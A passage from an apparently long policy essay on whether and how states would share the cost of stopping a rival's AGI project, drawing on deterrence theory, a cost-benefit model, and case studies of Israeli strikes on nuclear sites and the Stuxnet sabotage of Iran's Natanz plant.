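The same variables suggest that a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one. The monopolist would know from experience what AGI can do, while the other state would have to rely on a forecast. The monopolist's AI might also make the attack more effective and help the state withstand retaliation. A state that is behind would be attacking an already stronger opponent that may soon be able to retaliate much harder. But a monopolist might feel safe enough to wait, at least until a rival came close.

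Burdette and Demelash expect the leader to be more likely to stop the states behind it than they are to stop the leader. If they are right, this is awkward for MAIM, which relies on the states that are behind to deter the leader by threatening sabotage. An attack to preserve a monopoly would protect third states only from a second contender. It would be part of the attacker's own AI bid, motivated by private gain.

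A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the low estimate for war but frames the comparison in terms of "preventive attacks", which include strikes too limited for most people to call a war. A low probability of war therefore does not rule out a campaign of smaller attacks.

Other analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. Michael Mazarr of RAND supports the low estimate in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that neither would have reliable enough intelligence about the other's progress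 to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point in that progress at which to attack.

Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, and they add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In their view, an AI race could also turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war that neither side would have started over AI alone.

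Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Clark draws the uncomfortable conclusion from the study that teaching governments how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. By the same reasoning, it could make them more willing to pay for restraint in general, since a government that doubts the danger will not bomb a data centre or give up much trade to stop one.

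### What makes one state a threat to another

Private gain does not explain why a state with nothing to win for itself might still pay out of fear. In the 1980s the political scientist Stephen Walt examined what makes states afraid of one another. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will ally against the strongest state. Walt argued that they ally against the most *threatening* one, and identified four sources of threat:

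- **Aggregate power** is the total of a state's resources, such as its population, economy and technology.
- **Proximity** is how near it is.
- **Offensive capability** is its ability to attack others, as opposed to defending itself.
- **Intentions** are what others believe it wants to do with its power.

Walt studied the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that threat explained their choices better than power alone did.

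A successful AI bid would greatly increase the bidder's aggregate power and offensive capability. How threatened other states felt would then depend on how they saw the bidder's intentions. The same system might frighten one government and reassure another that had relied on the bidder's protection for decades. Many American allies would therefore probably fear a Chinese bid more than an American one, even though American AI is further ahead.

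Proximity is the hardest of the four to apply. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy The balance of power* gives the usual reason neighbours worry most, that states find it harder to project power over long distances. AI could weaken this effect, because a cyberattack or an influence campaign can reach any country with an internet connection. But drones and most missiles still have a limited range. A distant state may therefore have as much to fear from a rival's AI as a neighbour does, but much less to fear from the rival's retaliation.

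We cannot predict who will pay from exposure to a threat alone. Zeckhauser notes that the Soviet Union threatened the United States less than its NATO allies, yet the United States spent the most. Walt's theory is about which side a state will take, and a state can join a side while letting a stronger partner pay most of the cost. Walt also thought that very weak states were more likely than others to join the threatening state, so a small neighbour of the bidder might help to protect the project it fears.

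### A test with both kinds of exposure

A simple inequality can bring private gain, threat and retaliation together. A state acts against a rival's project if

*p* · *v* + *g* > *c* + *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the action succeeds, *v* is what success is worth to the state, and *g* is the state's private gain. The terms that count against acting are *c*, the cost of the action itself, and *r*, the retaliation the state expects. The state's exposure to the threat is measured by *v*, and its exposure to retaliation by *r*.

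In a hypothetical case, stopping a rival AI project is worth twice as much to a frontline state with no AI industry as to a distant power that has one.

| | Distant power | Frontline state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of success, *v* | 20 | 40 |
| Private gain, *g* | 10 | 0 |
| **Expected benefit, *p* · *v* + *g*** | **20** | **20** |
| Cost of acting, *c* | 5 | 5 |
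| Expected retaliation, *r* | 5 | 40 |
| **Expected cost, *c* + *r*** | **10** | **45** |
| Decision | Acts | Refuses |

Without its private gain, the distant power would only break even, with an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 10. The frontline state would refuse even if success were certain, because it would gain 40 and lose 45. It would pay if defences or a promise of protection brought the expected retaliation below 15, or if success were worth more than 90 to it. Some exposed states evidently decide that the threat is worse than retaliation, as Israel did when it bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

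Refusing to take part may not keep the frontline state safe. If the distant power attacks and the target retaliates against whatever is within reach, the frontline state gets its expected benefit of 20 but may suffer up to 40 in damage. Once the expected damage exceeds 20, the frontline state is better off if nobody attacks, and it has good reason to deny the attacker its airfields and lobby against the operation. The distant power still calculates a gain of 10 for itself because it leaves out the harm to the frontline state. If the full 40 fell on the frontline state, the two states together would be 10 worse off.

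Compensation would not solve this case, because the frontline state would need at least 20 to cover its expected losses, while the distant power could pay at most 10 before the attack stopped being worthwhile to it.

The inequality assumes that no other state will act. If another state is sure to stop the project, the first state gets *v* without doing anything, and only *g* gives it a reason to take part. With the figures above, the distant power would stay out too, since *g* is no larger than its costs. This is free riding again, and a state that joins an operation certain to succeed without it probably does so for its private gain. The inequality also includes *g* in full whether or not the action succeeds, because even a failed attack may slow the rival down. If *g* came only with success, the distant power's expected benefit would fall to 15, and it would still act.

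Apart from distance, *v* also depends on whether a state has nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI because the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a rival's AI breakthrough would threaten the survival of nuclear-armed states less than that of other states, so the states best able to stop a great power's project would have less need to stop it.

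### How the target can change the answer

In the same collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways for a state to avert attacks on its AI development, and each affects a different part of the inequality. It can protect its data centres by hardening or hiding them, which lowers *p*. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises *r*. Or it can reassure its rivals and offer them benefits such as shared technology, so they have less to gain from an attack.

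Two proposals for keeping the peace conflict over whether to protect data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating them to make attacks less tempting, whereas MAIM depends on their remaining vulnerable. Hardening might therefore both prevent a war and protect a state's AI project.

A target cannot easily threaten retaliation against an attacker it cannot identify. Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay covert. In the example, if secrecy cut the frontline state's expected retaliation from 40 to 10, that would be enough to make it act. Exposed states are therefore most likely to join the operations that are easiest to deny.

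Reassurance reduces fear of the bidder's intentions. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They concede that such a promise would be hard to believe if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, because the rewards of breaking it might exceed any penalty and a later government might want different things. But rivals may doubt that such power is possible or that the United States will get it, in which case a moderate increase in trust could be enough to keep them from attacking.

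Reassurance works on a state that is afraid, but less well if the state also wants something for itself. If reassurance halved the value of success to the distant power, from 20 to 10, that power's expected benefit would still be 15 against a cost of 10, and it would still attack.

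## Israel's strikes on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear sites, 1981 to 2025

Israel's economy is about a fiftieth the size of America's, yet Israel has started attacks on three nuclear programmes that much larger states also wanted to stop. If size alone determined which states act, Israel would have left these attacks to the larger states.

### Osirak, 1981

In the late 1970s France was building a research reactor, Osirak, for Iraq near Baghdad. The reactor worried other countries as well as Israel. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, American diplomats told Italy, another of Iraq's suppliers, in July 1979 that they strongly believed Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability. Iran, which shares a long border with Iraq, had even more to fear. But Iran wasn't interested when Israel proposed joint strikes in 1977, according to political scientist Matthew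 Fuhrmann's survey of such attacks, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iran changed its mind after Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Days later Iranian jets hit Osirak on their way home from another raid, but did little damage.

Israel tried to slow Iraq's nuclear programme with diplomacy and sabotage before it turned to an air raid. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists the risks of a raid: losing aircrews over a well-defended site, international sanctions, and war if the enemy responded on a large scale. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought it would be worse not to attack. He said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust.

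On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. All the aircraft returned, and Iraq, which was busy fighting Iran, did not hit back.

The raid took Ronald Reagan's administration by surprise, although Israel had given the previous administration clear signs of what it intended. Washington suspended deliveries of F-16s, the jets Israel had used, and helped Iraq draft a condemnation at the United Nations. Israel's foreign ministry called the suspension unjust and said Israel had acted in self-defence. The raid also embarrassed Saudi Arabia, whose airspace the Israeli jets had crossed. White House minutes quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describe the episode as one of the most dangerous situations the kingdom had ever faced.

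Israel had acted without American permission, but American protection limited the political consequences. A week after the raid, Reagan's national security adviser told him that he need not decide whether Israel had broken American law. On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for resolution 487 (1981). The resolution strongly condemned the attack, called on Israel to refrain from any more, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had proposed this approach, a harsh condemnation that would "draw the line on punishment". In 1982, when members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the Americans walked out and stayed away until the following February.

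Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak may have done less to delay an Iraqi bomb than it appears. Iraq lost the centrepiece of its nuclear programme and still had no weapon ten years later. But in *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She also found that it forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route.

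Before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq's nuclear effort lacked direction. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, international inspectors had access to it, and France had promised to shut it down if Iraq misused it. Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for know-how it could later have used in a better reactor outside the inspection system. After the raid, Saddam increased the number of scientists and the funding tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon.

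Both accounts can be partly right. The raid closed one route to a bomb, probably for years, and gave Iraq a stronger reason to look for another. Nobody knows how far Iraq would have got without it, since an unfocused programme can gain direction for other reasons, such as a long war with Iran. But the raid clearly didn't end the danger. The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the covert programme, and inspectors then dismantled it. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites during that war but missed others, partly because Washington didn't know they existed or where they were. The United States fired cruise missiles at another site in 1993. It spent far more dealing with Iraq after the raid than Israel had spent on the raid itself, but the 1991 war was fought over Kuwait, and stopping Iraq's bomb was only one of the American reasons for fighting it.

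### Al-Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Israel asked the United States to act first against a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told President George W. Bush, "I'm asking you to bomb the compound", according to Bush's memoir as reported by Ynetnews.

Bush had no doubt that the American air force could destroy the Syrian site. But he wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". The CIA also had only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. It had high confidence that the building housed a reactor, but it could not find the team that would have made a warhead. Four years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that this constrained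 Bush, because the intelligence agencies did not want to support another major operation that rested mainly on their own data.

President George W. Bush's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) reports that Vice President Dick Cheney favoured a strike, while the secretaries of state and defence and the national security adviser opposed one. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, later said that Cheney wanted an American attack to rebuild American deterrence, according to a summary in Daily Alert (2012). Abrams himself wanted Israel to attack, to rebuild its own deterrence after its war in Lebanon the year before. Both men thus expected the strike to bring the attacking state a private gain beyond the destruction of the reactor.

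Bush decided to expose the reactor publicly and deal with it through diplomacy. When he told Olmert, Olmert replied that Israel would act if the United States would not, and that Bush didn't want to know where or when. Israel believed it had to strike before the reactor started up, and its jets destroyed the building early on 6 September. *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, in The Times of Israel, cites an Israeli television report that dozens of Syrians and ten North Koreans were killed. Olmert phoned Bush hours after the strike to say he had done what was necessary, and Bush thanked him.

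Israel kept quiet publicly about its 2007 strike on Syria. World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel’s 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits this silence with sparing the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, a public humiliation and so helping to prevent a wider conflict. Assad did not retaliate, and few governments condemned the attack. The article also argues that consulting Washington beforehand made the Americans more understanding than they had been in 1981, even though they had refused to take part.

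Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, describes the strike on Syria's reactor as a delay that did not end the country's nuclear ambitions. Even if those ambitions survived, Syria did not rebuild the reactor, and Assad's government fell in December 2024 without having acquired a bomb.

The Syrian case is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the claim that the largest state bears the burden. The United States knew about the reactor, could have destroyed it more easily than Israel could, and had little to fear from Syria's armed forces. It refused to strike because success was worth less to it than to Israel, and a strike would have done it serious political damage. Perhaps Bush was free riding, assuming that Israel would strike anyway. But his plan to publicise the reactor fits badly with that explanation, since publicity would have deprived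 Israel of surprise.

### Iran, 2025

Iran's programme was much harder to destroy. Iraq's and Syria's programmes each depended on a single facility, whereas Fuhrmann listed six in Iran that an attacker would probably have to hit. Others feared Iran's programme too, and King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia had supported the idea of a preventive attack. For years Israel pressed the United States to act and relied on methods short of an attack, including joint cyber sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

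Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while Washington was still negotiating with Tehran. The think tank JISS presents the operation as an application of the Begin Doctrine, Israel's policy since 1981 of preventing its enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons. The doctrine helps to explain the motive, but Israel had held it for decades without bombing Iran. The biggest change was that an attack was now more likely to succeed and Iran was less able to retaliate. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed to retaliate on its behalf, and had damaged Iran's air defences. Assad's fall had also made it easier for Israeli aircraft to cross Syria.

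Israel began its 2025 campaign against Iran alone. Its forces wrecked the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz, hit nuclear facilities at Isfahan, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. But it could not complete the campaign without American help, because Iran had built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, under some 80 metres of rock. The conventional bomb best suited to reaching it was the American GBU-57, which weighs about 13,600 kilograms, and Israel had neither the bomb nor an aircraft able to carry it. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

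This was a "better-shot" good in Arce and Sandler's sense, but Israel, the smaller contributor, went first and made the United States' task easier. By the time the American B-2s arrived, Israel controlled much of the sky over Iran and had already absorbed nine days of retaliation. An exposed state may begin an operation it can't complete if it expects a stronger ally to join once the risk has fallen, though the ally may still refuse.

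Israel suffered far more from retaliation in 2025 than in 1981 or 2007. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, even though American forces helped shoot down many of the missiles. Israeli attacks killed about a thousand people in Iran. Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. It gave warning first, and nobody died. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

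Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated the setback at a few months in an early assessment that leaked to the press, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was closer to two years. The head of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

The larger uncertainty was about the uranium Iran had already enriched. When the war began, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough by the agency's standard for around ten bombs if enriched further. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60%. Inspectors lost track of the stock during the war, and at the end of 2025 they still could not verify where it was. Much of it may have survived the strikes that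 damaged the enrichment plants.

Chellaney argued in the first week of the war that the attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief had given a more careful version of the argument in 2011. She suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how far the target has got:

- A state with only a small programme may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find new suppliers.
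- A state partway to producing its own nuclear fuel could go either way, because the cost of a bomb has risen but so has the wish to deter another attack.
- A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its divided leaders to build the bomb.

She put Iran in the last group. This hypothesis rested on very few cases, and Iran had not tested a weapon by the end of 2025. But the strikes had not settled the matter either, since another war with Iran began in February 2026.

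### What predicts an attack on a nuclear programme

Israel was the attacker in all three cases, so they may reflect something peculiar to it. To find a general pattern, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for instance, a leader or cabinet-level official had authorised the use of force. They then tested statistically what distinguished these cases from the many in which no state planned an attack.

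There were only 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and several belonged to the same campaign, such as Iraq's repeated raids on Iran's power plant at Bushehr. Only one of the 16, the attack on al-Kibar, came after 2000. Governments also planned and then abandoned a modest number of other attacks.

Three things made an attack or a serious plan more likely:

- The two states had fought each other before.
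- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- Their foreign policy interests diverged.

Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past fighting, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a rough 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is very probably real, but its size is quite uncertain, as expected with so few cases. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but adds no evidence.

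Israel's choices fit this pattern. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel bombed its reactor. Algeria was unfriendly to Israel and may also have wanted a bomb, but Israel did not attack its nuclear plants. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

The study also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This finding may understate the effect of both, because the data include plans that leaders abandoned, so a government that prepared an attack and then decided against it can count as evidence of willingness. According to Fuhrmann's own survey, India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States left China's nuclear sites alone in the 1960s partly because the likely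 military consequences seemed too serious. The prospect of retaliation may do little to stop governments from planning attacks but still stop some of them from carrying them out.

The survey also shows that states wanting to attack a rival's nuclear site rarely find a partner. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear site, and Washington declined. After Israel bombed Osirak, Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help for a raid on Israel's own reactor at Dimona, but neither country was interested. Iran turned Israel down in 1977, and the United States did the same in 2007. Most of the states that refused had the means to help. The exception was the American bombing of Fordow, which came only after Israel had begun the war by itself.

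### What a state attacking a large AI power would lack

Israel acted when it believed its survival was at stake, the target was weak, it could bear the retaliation, and the United States would shield it from the worst consequences. A rival's AI project could provoke the same fear, but it would be harder to justify with evidence. Bush refused to bomb a Syrian building even though his intelligence agencies were confident it was a reactor, because they could not show it was part of a weapons programme. The purpose of a data centre is more ambiguous, since the same chips can run a bank's software or train a dangerous AI system.

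A large AI power would not be a weak target either. Its computing power is spread over many sites, probably too many to destroy without nuclear weapons, as Mazarr argues. A trained AI model would also be far easier to hide than Iran's missing 440 kilograms of uranium, because it is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site. Bombing would still destroy scarce chips, and rebuilding would take time, but people who knew how to build the system would probably survive. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about advanced nuclear programmes, an attack might also convince a hesitant government to commit fully to its AI project.

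Retaliation is the biggest difference, because both of the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. A cross-national study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked grows as it approaches a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. Fuhrmann's survey includes some plans to strike the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed states, including a Soviet plan against China in 1969, but only one attempt. Iraq, already under heavy American bombing, fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed.

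The United States protected Israel in 1981 and bombed Fordow for it in 2025. A state that attacked a Chinese AI project might also hope for American help, although the United States would risk nuclear war by giving it. If the project were American, the attacker would face US retaliation.

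## The American and Israeli cyber sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant

In 2008 Israel asked the United States for help in bombing the enrichment plant at Natanz, part of which Israeli forces wrecked seventeen years later. It wanted bunker-busting bombs and permission to fly over Iraq, where American troops were still fighting. *U.S. Rejected Aid for Israeli Raid on Iranian Nuclear Site* (Sanger, 2009) reports that President Bush deflected the request and told the Israelis that he had authorised new covert action to sabotage Iran's programme. CBS News' *Bush Rejected Israeli Plea To Raid Iran* adds that the White House offered to share more intelligence about the sabotage.

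The best-known part of the sabotage was Operation Olympic Games, which produced Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines). The operation was secret, so most evidence about money and motives comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

### What each state contributed

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that Bush had few good options when the operation began in 2006. European allies disagreed about sanctions because of the cost to their economies. After the false claims about Iraq's weapons, Bush had little credibility when he warned about Iran's. Vice President Cheney urged him to consider air strikes, but the administration reviewed the option and concluded that strikes would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect.

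Military and intelligence officials then proposed a cyberattack on Natanz's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so spies and unwitting helpers would have to carry the software in. One program mapped how the plant worked. A worm then changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while operators in the control room saw readings from normal operation. At first the Iranians did not know why the machines were failing and dismissed some of their own staff.

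The American National Security Agency and Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, developed the worm together. Aanonsen (2025) writes in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the CIA had overall responsibility for the operation. The United States tested the worm in its national laboratories on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, which were the same type as Iran's. Israel contributed technical skill and detailed intelligence about Natanz. It also tested the worm on nearly identical machines at Dimona, according to a New York Times article quoted by Schneier in *More Stuxnet News*.

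Estimates of the cost vary a lot. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, Jon Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure excludes the agencies' existing staff and infrastructure. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) reports that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant put the cost of the worm alone at $1 billion. In *Stuxnet*, the security writer Graham Cluley found that figure hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated. Neither estimate separates American from Israeli spending, so we can't say whether the United States paid more than its share.

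The Netherlands reportedly helped the United States and Israel get the worm into the plant. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. An Iranian engineer recruited by the AIVD got into Natanz as a technician and collected information about its computers. One source quoted in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) called this the most important route for getting the worm into the plant. De Volkskrant's investigation of January 2024 instead named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, and SecurityWeek reports one source's account that he installed an infected water pump. The accounts differ on who carried the worm in and how, but in both the man worked for the AIVD.

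Germany and Britain, and probably France, also gave some help, according to SC Magazine's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*. European firms would have lost trade under sanctions, but helping with sabotage had few drawbacks for these governments as long as the help stayed secret.

### Why Washington wanted Israel involved

The United States wanted Israel's skill and intelligence, but officials told Sanger that it also worked so closely with Israel to dissuade it from bombing Iran. They thought Israel would hold back only if it believed the sabotage was working, and that the surest way to convince the Israelis was to involve them in every part of the operation. President Obama, who continued the operation after 2009, told aides that if it failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy. He warned that Israel might attack and the fighting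 could spread across the region.

Joint-product theory predicts that a private gain of this kind can lead a state to pay. In the earlier numerical example, the distant power had no private gain and only broke even, with an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 10. Suppose that an ally's air strike would cause that power a loss of 40, and that joint sabotage cuts the chance of a strike from 50% to 25%. The sabotage then spares the power an expected loss of 10, which doubles its expected benefit to 20 and gives it a clear reason to pay.

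The United States would not have been the only country to gain from avoiding a regional war. But it had more to lose from one than most, because it had troops next door to Iran and was Israel's main protector. It also had its own reasons to fear an Iranian bomb. Israel's threat to attack Iran therefore better explains why the United States shared so much with Israel than why it acted at all.

Israel drew in the United States by being ready to attack Iran alone, which would have been more dangerous than sabotage, whereas the small allies in Olson's account leave the work to a larger state because they know it will act anyway. Israel's threat was believable because it had bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 after Bush declined to. But an exposed state that can get help this way has a reason to exaggerate its readiness to attack. Reuters' *US denied Israel bunker busters* (2009) reports that the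 White House could not tell whether Israel had decided to strike in 2008 or was trying to make Bush act more decisively.

### How much damage the worm did

The best public evidence comes from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used them in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to work out that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed in November 2009, its highest number until then. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of such machines could fail in a normal year, or up to about 220 in three months. If the 1,000 failed within about three months, the failure rate was more than four times normal.

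The trouble was concentrated in one of the plant's three centrifuge halls. In June 2009, 12 of that hall's 18 groups of centrifuges were enriching uranium, but by November only six were. Early in 2010, inspectors found 11 groups disconnected.

Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures, partly because speeds written into its code closely matched those of Iran's machines. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the control equipment the worm was designed to attack. Badly made parts might also have caused the failures, although that would not explain why the centrifuges had run well for so long.

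The date is uncertain too. The officials Sanger cited said that nearly 1,000 centrifuges were lost in the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public. If they meant the same loss, the inspection data support the earlier date.

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose even while centrifuges were breaking. In a February 2011 update quoted by Trade Arabia, Albright and his co-authors concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 but not the build-up of enriched uranium. They thought the losses might still matter later. Iran Times quotes their estimate that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had already deployed about 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 through ordinary breakage, leaving enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing another 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

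Two studies from 2013 cast doubt on how much the worm had achieved. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Jon Lindsay found "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best, as quoted by the Cato Institute. According to the institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the attack may even have helped Iran, because it learned to protect its plants better while the rest of the world believed its programme had suffered a major setback.

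Rising output shows the worm did not stop enrichment, but not how fast output would have grown without the attack. Barzashka herself acknowledged that growth might have been faster, in a quote in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* The Obama administration internally estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, while the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* suggests about a year. Since the stockpile kept growing, the lower figure seems more plausible, and the delay may have been even shorter.

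A small delay could still have been worth a lot to Washington if it persuaded Israel to wait. That depended more on what the Israelis believed about the sabotage than on how many centrifuges it broke. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 2025, but the worm can explain only part of that wait, because Iran also signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, which the United States left in 2018. If Barzashka is right, the belief that reassured Israel also made other governments less worried than they should have been, and the operation could have given the United States its private gain while doing little for the public good.

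### Who paid after the worm escaped

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet outside Natanz in the summer of 2010. It had spread to tens of thousands of computers around the world, according to NL Times. Obama's briefers said an error had let it escape on an engineer's computer, and they suspected that the Israelis had modified the code. Vice President Biden said the Israelis had gone "too far", but Sanger found it unclear who had made the error. Albright and colleagues instead explained some spread beyond the target as part of the design, because the worm had to spread among ordinary computers to have a good chance of reaching one that someone would connect to the plant.

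Many of the infected computers belonged to people with no connection to Iran's nuclear programme. The worm checked for particular equipment before it attacked, so most owners probably had to clean their computers but lost no machinery. The security experts who studied the worm published fixes that anyone could use, so Iran got some of its repairs for free, as Lindsay points out in the exchange with Kello.

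Exposure also deprived the United States of a secret weapon and put it in a more awkward position. Obama had worried that if Washington admitted using cyberweapons, other countries and hackers would feel justified in using them too. The United States had a lot to lose if they did, because no country depended more on computers.

Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011, but Sanger found little evidence of retaliation by June 2012. Aanonsen describes a widely held view that Stuxnet led Iran's security services to make cyberattack a priority, and links those services to a 2012 "wiper", a program that destroys the data on computers. In August 2012 a wiper called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Over the following months hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. American officials blamed Iran for both attacks.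 Iran had other grievances by then, including much heavier sanctions, so we can't be sure the attacks were revenge for Natanz.

If the attacks were retaliation, Saudi Arabia suffered much of the damage, though it had no say in Olympic Games and is not among the reported participants. Keeping the operation secret did not protect Saudi Arabia, which was within easy reach of Iran. An attack on an oil company was also less likely to start a war with the United States than an attack on an American base.

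### Whether secrecy makes it easier to share the cost

Secrecy helped bring in contributors. A Dutch government asked to join an air raid would have faced a public argument at home and the risk of open retaliation by Iran. A single recruit exposed it to much less risk, and he provided something that more American money could not easily have replaced. Because the attackers could deny the sabotage, Iran also faced no immediate public pressure to respond. Lindsay concluded that cyber operations appeal most to states that deterrence keeps from attacking openly, a description that would also fit rivals considering sabotage of a nuclear power's AI project.

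But secrecy limited what the contributors could achieve. Lindsay argues in *A Cyber Disagreement* that the attackers kept the damage small because the operation depended on Iran not noticing it. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, thinks cyber operations face this problem in general, because increasing their speed, intensity or control reduces the other two, and secrecy makes the trade-off harder. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, replies that repeated attacks can add up and that governments have mostly not yet tried to cause larger effects. They might try if the danger were greater, though larger effects would also be harder to hide.

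A secret contributor also gets no public credit. It can't point to its share when allies complain that it does too little, and the allies can't shame those that gave nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy for free riding is to agree in advance on each member's percentage of the costs, which would be very hard if members conceal those costs from one another. Intelligence services can still repay favours privately, but a partner needs to know what it is contributing to before it can ask for a fair return. The Dutch government reportedly knew that its agent was working to sabotage Iran's programme, but not that the sabotage involved a weapon like Stuxnet, so it may have been unable to assess the risk it was taking.

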